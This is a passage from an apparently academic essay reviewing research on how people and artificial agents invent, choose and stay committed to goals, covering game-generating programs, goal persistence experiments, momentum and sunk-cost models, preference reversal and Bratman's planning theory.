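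Molinaro and Collins review evidence that young children can work out what an adult is trying to achieve and pursue it by different steps, rather than merely imitating the adult's movements. People more readily adopt goals from those whose preferences resemble their own. A shared T-shirt colour can be enough to make them adopt a group member's goal, though familiarity, cultural similarity and power also have an effect. Researchers have yet to establish how people adjust for differences in ability when adopting goals, such as when they admire a concert pianist.

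People probably pick up a large share of their ordinary ambitions by copying others. They can't get all of them this way, because somebody had to have each goal before anyone could copy it. Copying also depends on existing preferences, since a person who copies selectively already prefers some people and some outcomes to others.

### Goals invented in play

Some goals appear to be neither copied from anyone nor useful. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments by Chu and Schulz in which children fetched objects from a room efficiently when an adult simply asked for them. When the adult asked them to do it playfully, the children made the task harder by adding unnecessary steps, such as following particular patterns on the floor. Adults also set themselves goals like this. In another paper, Chu and colleagues describe Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket car park.

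In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied inventions of this sort by asking people recruited online to create games. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and devised a single-player game with a scoring system that used only what was in the room. They described their game in ordinary language and could try it out and then revise it. The researchers removed duplicates and games that broke the rules or were too unclear or complicated to use, which left 98 games.

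The researchers translated every game by hand into a small programming language adapted from a standard notation for planning problems. Each program must specify what the player has to do and how that is scored. It may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. Programs combine relations between objects, such as a ball being in a bin, with expressions for order in time, such as "once", "then" and "until". The program for a simple throwing game could require that the player holds a ball, that the ball then moves without being held, and that it comes to rest in the bin. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing and return a score.

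The expressions for time let a program specify how a player must reach the end state, as well as the end state itself. A player who walks to the bin and drops the ball in produces the same end state as one who throws it from the bed, but has not played the game. Rolf and Asada's definition of a goal as a set of world states cannot distinguish these two players unless the states include a record of how they came about.

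The games were both conventional and inventive. When the researchers ignored which objects were involved, five structures accounted for almost half of all occurrences in the programs, but 63 of the 126 distinct structures occurred only once. People also used common sense about objects without being told to. They threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls.

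Davidson and colleagues then built a model to generate new games. It gives each program $g$ a score for how human-like it is:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

The vector $\phi(g)$ lists 89 features of the program, such as its size, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether what it requires appears physically feasible based on recordings of people's play. To train the weights $\theta$, the researchers made a much larger set of corrupted games by randomly regenerating parts of the real programs, then adjusted the weights so that real games scored higher than corrupted ones.

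A search procedure called MAP-Elites uses this score to find new games. It keeps an archive divided into niches, each for a different type of game. At each step it takes a game from the archive, alters it at random, and works out which niche the result belongs to. The new game enters the archive if its niche is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. The niches prevent the search from producing only versions of one good throwing game. The final archive held 2,000 games, half of which scored above the median human-made game.

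A high score from a model's own scoring function proves little, so the researchers asked 100 new participants to rate games without knowing who or what had made them. They gave 892 sets of ratings, each covering seven qualities on five-point scales. Some generated games shared a niche with a human game ("matched") and others did not ("unmatched"). The differences below show how much higher the human games scored, after statistical adjustment for the particular raters and games.

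| Quality | Human games against matched games | Human games against unmatched games |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

None of the differences from the matched games was statistically significant. The unmatched games were clearly worse on the first three qualities, but not on creativity. Some combined sensible but unrelated parts, such as throwing a golf ball and placing blocks.

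This is a real achievement, but a narrower one than "indistinguishable from human goals" suggests. Agreement between raters was fairly low, which makes small differences hard to detect. The model did well on the kinds of games people had already created and noticeably less well on other kinds, and people tended to find games with higher scores less creative. The language also suits games better than life goals. Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

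The study bears on the barrier argument because it shows that engineers can specify a mechanism that forms limited kinds of goals without a full account of how people form theirs. But the program that invents a throwing game has no inclination to throw anything. The study also doesn't establish where that inclination comes from in people, because its participants invented games at an experimenter's request, for ten dollars plus a two-dollar bonus if the game met the requirements.

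### The regress problem

Either people have some goals that they didn't choose for their value, or some things have value for them independently of the goals they already have. Otherwise, every goal would depend on an earlier one. A student might choose medicine for the salary, which she values because she wants a comfortable home, which she values because of some other goal. Traced back far enough, this chain would reach a newborn who needs a goal in order to choose her first goal.

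Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that if people choose among goals by a higher-level standard, such as how much mental effort each would take, one still has to explain why they have that standard and not another. A standard for choosing standards raises the same question again.

The simplest answer is that nobody chooses their first goals. Babies are born with set points for warmth and food, which evolution fixed. This stops the regress of explaining each goal by an earlier one, and it is hard to see how any account could do without it. But it doesn't explain how people come to have goals like becoming a doctor. Molinaro and Collins doubt that evolution could have supplied people's varied rewards one by one, since people spend scarce resources on sudoku and foot races, which have little to do with survival. If all later goals are instead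 subgoals of the innate ones, people should drop them when they no longer serve the innate ones. A student who wants to be a doctor might change her mind if she learned that doctors would in future be poor, cold and badly fed, but some students would not.

Conflict between innate drives could supply the missing step. Muraven's *Creating Complex Goals* begins with a baby who needs to be close to her mother but also needs to explore, which she can't do while being held. Neither need stays satisfied for long, so switching between them repeats the problem, as it did for the robot that shuttled between the kitchen and its charger. Eventually the baby finds that her mother's smile can partly replace being held. She can then explore while looking back from time to time, and getting a smile becomes a goal in its own right. Muraven thinks that repeated compromises of this kind lead to wanting spoken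 approval, then good grades, then a place in society. Children try different solutions through chance, imitation and teaching, so one becomes a reader and another an athlete.

Under the drive formula, a compromise would attract the baby because it lowers her drive, and she needs no planner to prefer it. Suppose each need has a shortfall of 40 when she neglects it completely. In her mother's arms or alone on the floor, she meets one need fully and neglects the other, so her drive is 1,600. If the smile leaves both needs half met, each shortfall is 20 and her drive is about 566.

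This account is an advance on Muraven's earlier paper, *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, which left open how simple goals develop into complex ones. It is still mostly a plausible story. The essay illustrates it with the baby but offers no experiment in which more conflict led to more complex goals. The calculation also makes the smile valuable only as a way to meet the two original needs, which is enough to make it a subgoal. Muraven holds that it becomes a goal in its own right, but he does not say what produces the change. His account explains why children's goals become more abstract better than it explains why children come to hold any of them for its own sake.

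Amir and colleagues instead try to find a standard for goals that does not depend on already having a goal. They define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Patterns that rank equally form one "telic state", from the Greek for an end or purpose. If you only want to walk to the park, all the routes from your house belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one telic state and the rest belong to another.

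This lets Amir and colleagues judge a goal by the telic states it creates. They propose a test called telic-controllability, which requires that the agent be able to reach every telic state from its usual behaviour through a series of limited changes in its policy. At move three, a chess player can't yet translate the goal of checkmate into moves. Control of the centre is a better goal for now because she can see how to get it. Amir and colleagues argue that being able to reach one's telic states is useful whatever one wants, so preferring goals that allow this need not start another regress.

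In their demonstration, a simulated agent moves at random along a line and prefers to end up in one region and avoid another. When they move the desired region further away, the agent can no longer reach it with a change of the permitted size. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate state that the agent can reach and from which the desired region is within range. This is a neat way to generate subgoals, but the algorithm takes the agent's current goal as an input, so it revises a goal that somebody has already supplied.

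A more basic problem is that reversing an agent's preferences, so that it seeks the region it used to avoid, leaves controllability unchanged. Patterns that ranked equally before still rank equally, so the telic states are the same. Controllability therefore cannot explain why anyone has a goal and not its opposite. An agent that is indifferent to everything does even better on this test, since it has a single telic state and is always in it. Amir and colleagues do trade the fineness of the distinctions an agent draws against effort, which would count against total indifference but does not solve the reversal problem. They claim only that telic states "may point towards a way out". The proposal seems more useful for explaining why people who already want something favour goals they can manage.

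A less ambitious reply is that people don't choose every goal for its value. Gareth Wild need not have found parking spaces valuable before he decided to collect them. Once he had decided, an empty space he had never used was worth something to him. Molinaro and Collins report that people can immediately value a new, otherwise neutral outcome that fits their current goal, and learn from it as they would from a reward. So people can start to value something after they adopt a goal as well as before, and Juechems and Summerfield may be right that the choice of goal is partly arbitrary.

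It is easy to build a system that proposes goals at random, as the game generator shows, and innate drives or other people's example could narrow the proposals. This mechanism would give an agent its first invented goal without a regress of earlier goals. But it would also propose another goal a moment later, and nothing described so far would stop the agent from dropping the first.

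## How people choose a goal and stay with it

### Choosing by value and cost

On a free Saturday the student could revise, visit her parents or clean the kitchen. She could compare these goals by estimating how good each outcome would be, how likely she is to achieve it, and how much time and effort it would take. O'Reilly describes the brain as selecting goals in a similar way. In his account, the orbitofrontal cortex keeps track of outcomes such as food or company, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds plans, and the anterior cingulate cortex combines the value of the outcome with the effort and uncertainty of the plan. These three frontal areas exchange signals until they settle on an outcome and a plan that suit each other. The basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, then either let this combination control behaviour or block it, in which case the search starts again with another plan.

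O'Reilly and his colleagues built a simulated rat named Emery that chooses among goals. Emery's maze has meat, water, sugar and vegetables in four different places. On each run it lacks two things, such as water and vitamins, and it may find that the meat is rotten or the vegetables are bitter. It heads for the target that best meets its needs, given these risks. So engineers can already specify how to choose among goals by value and cost, provided somebody supplies the list of goals. O'Reilly acknowledges that many models assume such a list, while people keep adding to theirs.

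A full comparison also takes a lot of computation. Suppose the student has 50 possible goals, and reaching each one takes ten steps with two options at every step. To compare the goals by their best plans, she would have to check $50 \times 2^{10} = 51{,}200$ sequences of actions. If she picked a goal first and planned only for that one, she would have to check 1,024.

### Habitual goals, flexible plans

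People seem to take this shortcut. Cushman and Morris tested for it with a task involving a series of decisions in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). Holton, Niv and O’Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), summarize the result: participants tended to select goals by model-free strategies, but used model-based planning to reach the goals they had selected. (This is Jill O’Reilly, not the Randall O’Reilly who built Emery.)

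The model-free rule works for goals as it does for actions, except that the learner stores a value for each goal. Suppose the student sets out for a Thai restaurant, finds the road closed, ends up in a burger bar and has an excellent evening. If she also chose her goals by planning, she would learn that the burger bar is good. Under the model-free rule, she records only which goal she chose and how well things turned out, so she raises the value of the Thai restaurant even though she never got there. If that value was 0.5, the evening was worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new value is 0.75. Tomorrow she will be more likely to choose the Thai restaurant, and she will plan a route around the closed road.

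The shortcut works best for goals that come up repeatedly, such as where to eat. A school-leaver considering medicine has no stored value from previous medical careers, so she can't apply the shortcut directly. She would have to use the value of something similar, such as how much she enjoyed biology lessons.

The findings also conflict with a common design in hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses among stored routines called options. Each option has rules for when it can start, what to do and when to stop. If the routine is fixed, choosing the goal also fixes the means, but Cushman and Morris's participants remained flexible about the means. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue for nearly the reverse, in which a goal-directed process can choose a habitual sequence of actions. The two proposals are compatible if they apply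 to different levels. A person may decide out of habit to go to work, then plan a route around roadworks, and change gear without thinking.

### Crossing the Rubicon

Neither kind of selection explains why the student keeps cleaning the kitchen once she has started. In 1987 Heckhausen and Gollwitzer proposed that people think differently before and after they commit to a goal, and named the change after the river that Caesar crossed when he could no longer turn back. O’Reilly and his colleagues later arrived at a similar theory independently and turned it into a model of the brain. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, an online account of the theory, sets out the process in six steps, which the student might go through as follows:

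1. She has no active goal and notices things she could do, including an overdue essay.
2. She compares the options cautiously, taking into account effort, risk and how much she wants each outcome.
3. She commits to the essay. Her brain now holds in memory the plan, the expected benefit and the expected cost.
4. The plan favours actions that serve it, such as opening her notes. She can adjust it as she goes along without reopening the choice of goal.
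5. She checks her progress against the expectations she stored in step 3. If the essay is taking much longer than expected, she may try harder or give up.
6. She finishes or abandons the essay, feels satisfied or disappointed, and corrects her estimates for next time.

The theory's main claim is that she uses one value function in step 2 and another from step 3 onwards. The first favours the best ratio of benefit to cost, which usually means something quick and easy. The second gives extra weight to finishing whatever she chose. O'Reilly thinks she has to choose cautiously in step 2 because the second function makes it so hard to stop.

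There are at least two good reasons to build an agent this way. First, small lapses add up. An agent that picks each action partly at random might stray from its goal on only 2 per cent of steps, but if a single lapse ruins the task, it will complete 50 steps successfully only about 36 per cent of the time. Second, failure is more informative when the agent has committed to its goal. A student who half-heartedly tries to learn the violin and fails won't know whether the goal was too hard or she didn't practise enough.

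Much of O'Reilly's evidence for two value functions comes from everyday procrastination. People put off their taxes, finally start, find that it isn't so bad, and dread it just as much the following year. A single value function could produce the same pattern if people overestimated how unpleasant taxes would be. O'Reilly could answer that experience should correct an overestimate, but apparently doesn't. Some people instead do the hardest task first, which psychologists call precrastination. He suggests that they do this to get rid of the dread, and that they are more likely to do it when they can't avoid the task. This condition makes his explanation testable, because without it the theory would allow either order at any time.

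A worse problem for a strict version of the theory is that if people stop evaluating other goals once they have committed to one, it is unclear how they ever switch to a better one. O'Reilly's fifth step lets them leave a goal that is going badly, but something much better can turn up while the current goal is going as expected.

### The fishing-net experiment

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) uses a game that separates these two reasons for leaving. Players fill a net with octopus, crab or fish. On each trial, they see how much of each they could add and choose one. A net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses everything already in it. Players have a fixed number of trials and earn 25 pence for each full net, but nothing for a partly full one.

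Net sizes range from 12 to 72 units. The offers start at around 6 and drift slightly from trial to trial, but on any trial each has a 10 per cent chance of jumping and a 10 per cent chance of dropping, in either case to a level 3 to 9 units from where it started. The player has a reason to leave if the current catch becomes scarce, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or if another becomes plentiful, which they call temptation.

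Suppose a player has 18 crabs in a net that holds 40, the crab offer has fallen to 2, and the fish offer is 10. A short-sighted player would compare the 20 crabs she could have after this trial with the 10 fish, and stay. A player who assumes that offers won't change would switch, because filling the net would take 11 more trials with crabs and only 4 with fish. But offers do change, and the crab offer might recover. The best model that Holton and colleagues tested, the tree-search model, therefore simulates many possible futures for all three offers and chooses the offer that fills the net soonest on average. They treat it as an approximation of optimal play.

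This model predicted the choices of 30 healthy adults better than the simpler ones did, so people were not playing crudely. But they stayed with their catch more than it recommended. To measure how much more, Holton and colleagues fitted each person's choices to

$$P(\text{switch}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 V)}}$$

where $V$ is the advantage of switching according to the model, in effect the number of trials it would save. When $V = -\beta_0/\beta_1$, the person is equally likely to switch or stay. For an unbiased player this happens at zero. A player whose figure is 3 needs to save about three trials before switching becomes as likely as staying. Holton and colleagues describe the bias as universal among their participants, and it was fairly stable between sessions. It also grew as the net filled up, even after they accounted for the fact that a fuller net really is worth more.

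As people got closer to a full net, temptation and frustration both had less effect on their choices, but the effect of temptation shrank more. A player with a nearly full net of crabs would still notice if the crabs ran out, but might ignore a glut of fish. This is a problem for the strict Rubicon theory, because other goals lost influence gradually instead of dropping out as soon as people committed to one.

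Holton and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. In a second session outside the scanner, they flashed the three sea creatures on the screen for half a second before each choice and asked players to click where each had been. Players knew that this had no effect on the offers. They were faster and more accurate for the creature they were collecting, and those with a larger advantage tended to have a stronger persistence bias, with a correlation of 0.50. The longer players had pursued a creature, the more accurately they remembered its location, but their memory for the alternatives didn't get measurably worse. A later review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly nevertheless presents this as people filtering out the alternatives.

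In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose with progress towards a full net. This happened between choices, when there were no offers on the screen. The signal was stronger in people with a larger persistence bias and in those who paid more attention to their current goal, but these correlations (0.46 and 0.48) are imprecise because the study had only 30 people. As the net filled, the value of the alternatives stopped affecting activity in the ventral striatum, which tracks reward prediction errors, but activity in the anterior cingulate cortex continued to track that value.

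A scan can't show that the vmPFC makes people persist, so Holton and colleagues also compared 23 patients who had brain lesions with 27 healthy people of similar age. They searched the whole brain for areas where damage was associated with less persistence, and only an area in the vmPFC passed their statistical threshold. Five patients had damage there. Four of them also had damage at the spot identified in the scans of healthy people, and those four persisted less than both the other patients and the healthy group.

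The five patients also filled their nets faster than the other patients, by about three-quarters of a trial per net. The brain damage therefore seems to have improved their performance, because everybody else held on for too long. But their lead over healthy people was only about a third of a trial, which could easily be chance. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, which counts against the idea that they forgot what they were collecting. Holton and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for the four patients picked out by the scans alone, although four or five patients is a very small sample. The check on those four matters because it would be nearly circular to choose patients for low persistence and then find that they do well in a game where persistence is a disadvantage.

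### Momentum

The fishing-net players lost their catch if they switched, so they may have stayed only because they hated losing it. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed that penalty in *Building momentum*. In their game, players collect tokens for three suits, called cat, hat and car. On each round they choose a suit and receive one of its tokens with some probability. In most versions, seven tokens complete a suit and earn 10 points, and an incomplete suit earns nothing. Players can switch suits at any time and keep the tokens they have collected.

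The probabilities changed every 30 rounds. One suit might succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, and then a different suit would become the best. A player could therefore find that the suit she had nearly completed had become slow to finish. Players knew when a change happened but had to work out which suit was now best.

When the suit with the most tokens didn't have the best odds, players generally still preferred it. This is partly sensible, since a suit that needs one more token may be the quickest to finish even at poor odds. Aenugu and O'Doherty allowed for this by comparing people with a program that estimates how soon each suit will be complete, and found that people still favoured past progress too much. People completed fewer suits than the program, especially when the odds were very unequal. In another version, players knew at the start of each block that one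 suit had odds of 80 per cent and the others 20, but not which suit it was. They did better but still showed the bias.

Aenugu and O’Doherty explain this with an analogy to physics, where momentum is mass times velocity:

$$\text{goal momentum} = \text{progress accrued} \times \text{current rate of progress}$$

Progress is the fraction of the goal that is complete. Suppose a player has five of seven cat tokens and two of seven hat tokens. Choosing cats used to yield a token 80 per cent of the time and choosing hats 20 per cent, but the odds have just swapped.

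| | Cat suit (5 of 7) | Hat suit (2 of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a token now | 20% | 80% |
| Expected rounds to finish | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 |
| Momentum, using the new odds | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Momentum, using the old odds | 0.57 | 0.06 |

She should switch to hats, and the formula gives the same answer if she knows the new odds. She mistakenly stays with cats when her estimate of the rate is out of date. She also learns nothing new about hats while she keeps trying for cats, so she continues to think the hat suit is slow.

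The full model shows how slowly these estimates can change. It gives each goal the value $Q = vm + b$, where $m$ is the fraction complete, $v$ is the learned rate of progress and $b$ is a general liking for that goal. After each round it updates both learned numbers:

$$\delta = \gamma Q' - Q, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,\delta\,m, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $Q'$ is the goal's value after the round, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts future value. If the player gets no token, $Q'$ equals $Q$, so $\delta$ is negative but small. With the model's starting values of $v = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, and with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, the cat suit is worth 0.457 and the hat suit 0.243. One round without a token lowers the cat suit's value only to 0.443. On these values alone, the player would keep preferring cats through 20 such rounds in a row, two-thirds of the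 time before the odds change again.

Momentum predicted players' choices better than the alternatives that Aenugu and O'Doherty tested. All the models included a term for the tendency to repeat recent choices, so that tendency alone doesn't explain momentum's advantage. Players also returned to nearly complete suits after leaving them, which a reluctance to switch wouldn't explain.

A forward-looking model with poorly learned odds also reproduced the main patterns. A further experiment separated it from the momentum model by making the suits four, six and eight tokens long. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to complete either suit, but has completed half of one and three-quarters of the other. Once fitted to people's choices, the forward-looking model predicted the short suit too often, and the momentum model came closer to what people did. But the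 momentum model didn't capture their reluctance to choose the middle-sized suit when the odds were similar. In the first experiment, it fitted 72 per cent of players better than a rival model that sticks with whichever suit yields tokens most often. When players knew how unequal the odds were, this fell to 58 per cent, and the players whom the rival model described better completed more suits.

### Sunk costs

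A sunk cost, in economics, is time, money or effort that a person has already spent and can't get back. Since no decision can recover it, it shouldn't influence what she does next, but it often does. The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they carry on with a failing project to avoid accepting the loss. Researchers have found similar behaviour in rodents.

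People are right to consider how much their past work has shortened what remains, though this can look like the same error. If the student has finished three years of a five-year degree, she has two years left, whereas a different five-year degree would take her five. She would be making the error only if the three years made her stay when leaving was better even after counting this advantage. The fishing-net study accounted for this distinction by using a model that included the full value of a partly filled net before measuring the bias.

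But people can commit to a goal before they have invested anything in it. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others only afterwards. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal once they learned the costs, though they had invested nothing in either one. Cheng and colleagues also found commitment without prior investment. Even if people count the thought that goes into choosing as a sunk cost, a few seconds of thought is a very small investment to cause such strong persistence. People may also want to appear consistent, particularly when an experimenter is watching, which would be a different mechanism from either loss aversion or commitment to the goal itself.

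Sunk costs probably add to persistence, but they can't be the whole explanation. The suits game is further evidence of this, because players who switched lost none of their progress.

### Three uses of stubbornness

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that much of this apparent error comes from mechanisms that are useful outside the laboratory. They propose that commitment serves three functions.

The first reason to stay with a goal is that it saves mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore the ingredients for every other dish in the shop. She also avoids the effort of repeatedly switching between plans, and if she has asked a housemate to buy the pasta, changing her mind would waste his effort too. The attention results from the fishing-net study fit this idea. But the effort of switching can't fully explain why people keep a goal, because they often go to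 considerable trouble to reach it by other means. If the usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, they may drive to another one instead of cooking something else.

Commitment may also protect a choice from passing temptations. People's preferences can temporarily reverse when a smaller reward is close, so the cook might want a takeaway when she walks past the shop at six, even though she would have rejected the idea that morning. If she is thinking about lasagne, she may not notice the shop. The review cites an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to identify a tempting word such as "basketball". This is some evidence for the mechanism, but slower word recognition doesn't show that someone would turn down a takeaway.

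The third function of goals is to supply motivation when the real reward is distant or abstract. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick pointed out that people take up a sport for exercise or company, but during the match they want to win. A player can use "put the ball in the net" to decide what to do in the next five seconds, but not "be healthy and have friends". A child may work on a tower of blocks for half an hour and knock it down as soon as it is finished, so she can't have wanted to use it afterwards. On this view, choosing a goal makes progress towards it rewarding in itself.

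One unsolved problem about the origins of goals is how something a person adopts as a means becomes something she wants for its own sake. If selecting a goal itself attaches a reward to it, that would help explain the change, because she would not first have to discover that the goal is valuable. But Holton, Niv and O'Reilly list when and how goals become intrinsically rewarding among their open questions, so they identify this step without explaining how it works.

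The three functions could also depend on different mechanisms. A bonus for the current goal would make it more attractive by a fixed amount, while a filter would weaken the effect of everything else. The fishing-net results favour a filter, or at least something in addition to a bonus. Adding a constant to the value of crabs would make a player slower to leave them for any reason, but wouldn't make her less sensitive to a glut of fish than to a shortage of crabs. The experiment by Chu and Schulz, in which people had only just chosen, fits a bonus as well as it fits a filter.

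### How much commitment is enough?

Whether persistence is an error depends partly on how suddenly circumstances change. Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated many versions of their game and compared the best results that momentum and forward planning could achieve. When the odds drifted gradually, the two did almost equally well, although momentum needs much less computation. When the odds reversed suddenly, momentum did worse. Their experiment with people used sudden reversals, and offers in the fishing-net game could jump on any trial. Both experiments therefore tested people in conditions where persistence is especially likely to lead to worse results.

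This supports a limited version of the claim that stubbornness is useful. A rule can be good overall and still lead people to make mistakes in situations it doesn't fit. The broader claim is harder to test, because almost any excessive persistence in a laboratory could be useful somewhere else. The lesion study doesn't settle it either, because it measured only how well patients did on the fishing task. Holton and colleagues expect that narrowing attention to the current goal would usually help in ordinary life, which implies that the patients with vmPFC damage should do worse there.

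For someone building an agent, a basic form of commitment is easy to specify. Aenugu and O’Doherty's models all use a rule of this form for the probability of staying with the current goal:

$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + c_G + \beta A)}}$$

The term $A$ is the current goal's advantage over the best alternative, and $\beta$ controls how much that advantage matters. The penalty for switching is $c$, and $c_G$ grows with how often the agent has recently chosen the same goal. If the best alternative is better by 1, then $A = -1$. With $\beta = 1$ and both $c$ and $c_G$ at zero, the agent stays with its current goal 27 per cent of the time. Raising $c$ to 2 makes it stay 73 per cent of the time, which would be enough to stop the random goal generator from dropping each goal a moment after proposing it.

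The formula doesn't determine how large $c$ should be, and too much commitment is as bad as too little. The three functions of commitment suggest when $c$ should be larger. If commitment saves thought, people should commit more strongly when there are many alternatives or when learning about them takes a lot of effort. If it protects against temptation, they should commit more strongly when they expect to be tempted. If it supplies motivation, they should commit more strongly to climbing a mountain than to getting lunch, because eating when hungry is already rewarding. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave these predictions to future research, along with the more basic question of whether people can adjust their commitment to their circumstances at all.

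## How long-term plans govern present action

The experiments on commitment lasted minutes, but the student's goal is ten years away. On most evenings, nothing she does will bring it visibly closer. To have any effect, the goal must influence whether she reaches for the textbook or the phone in the next second.

### Nobody can act at a distance in time

An agent can act only in the present, even when it plans for next year. In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) imagines agents who exist for only a moment but can foresee the distant future and care about it. Their plans are "ballistic", like a plan for landing a Mars rover that nobody can steer on the way down. A ten-year project would take a long succession of such agents, and the one who started it could not be sure the others would cooperate. The student lasts longer than a moment, but if she decides tonight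 to study next Tuesday, she will still have to open the book herself on Tuesday.

An activity can last a long time without a long-term plan. A pigeon may forage all morning by pecking at whichever seed is nearest. It keeps going because there is always another seed nearby, and it need not have any idea of anything beyond the next one. The next step towards a medical degree, however, is often duller than everything else in the room, so its immediate appeal can't explain why a student takes it.

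An agent also has to keep a project going while its motives change, as Ferrero (2022) points out in *Agency and time*. Some of these changes are regular enough to calculate.

### Preferences that reverse

People and other animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Researchers often describe this with a hyperbolic formula:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, and someone can have either 50 on day 10 or 80 on day 12. On day 0 the larger reward is worth $80/13 = 6.2$ to her and the smaller one $50/11 = 4.5$, so she intends to wait. On day 10 the larger reward is worth $80/3 = 27$ and the smaller one 50, so she takes the 50. Her preference changes between day 7 and day 8, although the rewards are the same and she has learned nothing new about them.

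This wouldn't happen if rewards lost a constant 10 per cent of their value for each day of delay. Two extra days would then always multiply a reward's value by 0.81, and since $0.81 \times 80 = 64.8$, she would prefer the larger reward however far off both rewards were.

*The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* (Johnson and Grabenhorst, 2025) reviews evidence of such reversals. In one study, people were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack to eat immediately than one to eat in a week. Effort can work similarly. When people could earn a larger reward by typing words backwards, the effort put them off less if it was a day or a month away. Only people who don't much enjoy mental effort showed this pattern. The student can therefore sincerely promise to work hard next month. Across six studies of behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening, a median of 47 per cent of people who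 formed an intention failed to carry it out. Reversals can't explain all of these failures, since people also forget, fall ill or miss the bus.

One remedy is to remove the temptation in advance. In one experiment, three of ten pigeons consistently pecked a key that prevented the smaller, sooner reward from being offered. The student could leave her phone with a friend tonight, but she can't remove all the films, friends and other careers that might tempt her over ten years.

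Even without discounting, she could have a good case for taking every evening off if she judges each one separately. Ten years contain about 3,650 evenings, and missing any one of them won't stop her from becoming a doctor. Tenenbaum argues in *Precis of rational powers in action* that many theories of rationality concentrate on momentary choices between sharply defined outcomes and treat long-term ends, which no single action can achieve, as an afterthought. Such ends also don't fully specify what would count as achieving them.

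### Bratman's planning theory

Michael Bratman argues that people make partial plans and fill them in as they go. A student who decides at eighteen to become a doctor doesn't also decide where she will work or what she will read on a particular Tuesday in her third year, and she couldn't sensibly do so yet. As Ferrero summarizes the theory, intentions about the future settle what a person is to do later, belong to larger plans in which means serve ends, and normally stay stable over time.

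A partial plan governs what a person does in the meantime because she has to work out the missing steps. If she has decided to become a doctor, she needs to get into medical school. Once there, she needs to pass an anatomy exam on Thursday, so she has to learn the muscles of the forearm tonight. If she intended to become a doctor but never worked out how, her plan would be incoherent.

The plan also rules out options that conflict with it. Suppose a friend invites her to help sail a yacht across the Atlantic during the exam period. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) argues that such options tend to drop out before a person works out how much she values them. A mechanism that admitted options purely on their value couldn't exclude the voyage this way, because she might value it highly.

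People also resist reconsidering their intentions. Holton and colleagues report the view that people need more evidence to re-evaluate an intention than they needed to form it. A person who has decided to wait for the 80 does not compare 27 with 50 on day 10, because she treats the question as closed. When she should reopen it is a separate problem, which programmers who build software on Bratman's theory also face.

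Chrisoula Andreou, whose work Ferrero summarizes, questions why the person should keep it closed. If rationality takes a person's values as given, it is unclear why her values on day 0 should override the ones she has on day 10. Bratman replies that she can recognize that the later preference is temporary and doesn't represent her standpoint over time. His argument is about what she ought to do and doesn't show that people's brains contain lasting intentions of the kind he describes.

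### A lasting project without lasting intentions

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* calls Bratman's view the distal conception of agency and contrasts it with the proximal conception, which holds that every decision is about what to do right now. On the proximal view, someone who spends half a day assembling IKEA furniture makes a long series of such decisions, and they add up to a project because her values and her knowledge of the situation stay much the same. Chandra Sripada defends a version of this view called valuationism, which holds that people consult stored values at each decision and that intentions explain little.

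The proximal view needs little beyond the model-based learner that recalculates the value of its actions whenever it acts. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* describes three decades of impressive support for the idea that people choose by comparing the values of their options. It also acknowledges critics who argue that several routes to action do not involve value.

The two views predict different behaviour:

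| Situation | If stable values hold the project together | If a lasting intention does |
|---|---|---|
| Two people have the same values and information, but only one has already decided | They behave alike | The one who has decided is more likely to keep to that option |
| An alternative becomes more attractive for an hour | The person switches | She often carries on |
| An attractive option conflicts with the project | She weighs it up | It usually drops out first |
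| The goal gradually loses its value | She stops once something else is worth more | She may continue for a while |

Some evidence on commitment supports an account based on intentions. In Chu and Schulz's experiment, people kept a goal that they had merely chosen, even after they learned the drawbacks of pursuing it. A valuationist can reply that choosing a goal raises its value, but would then be accepting much of the intention account, because a stored decision that affects later choices is much of what Bratman means by an intention.

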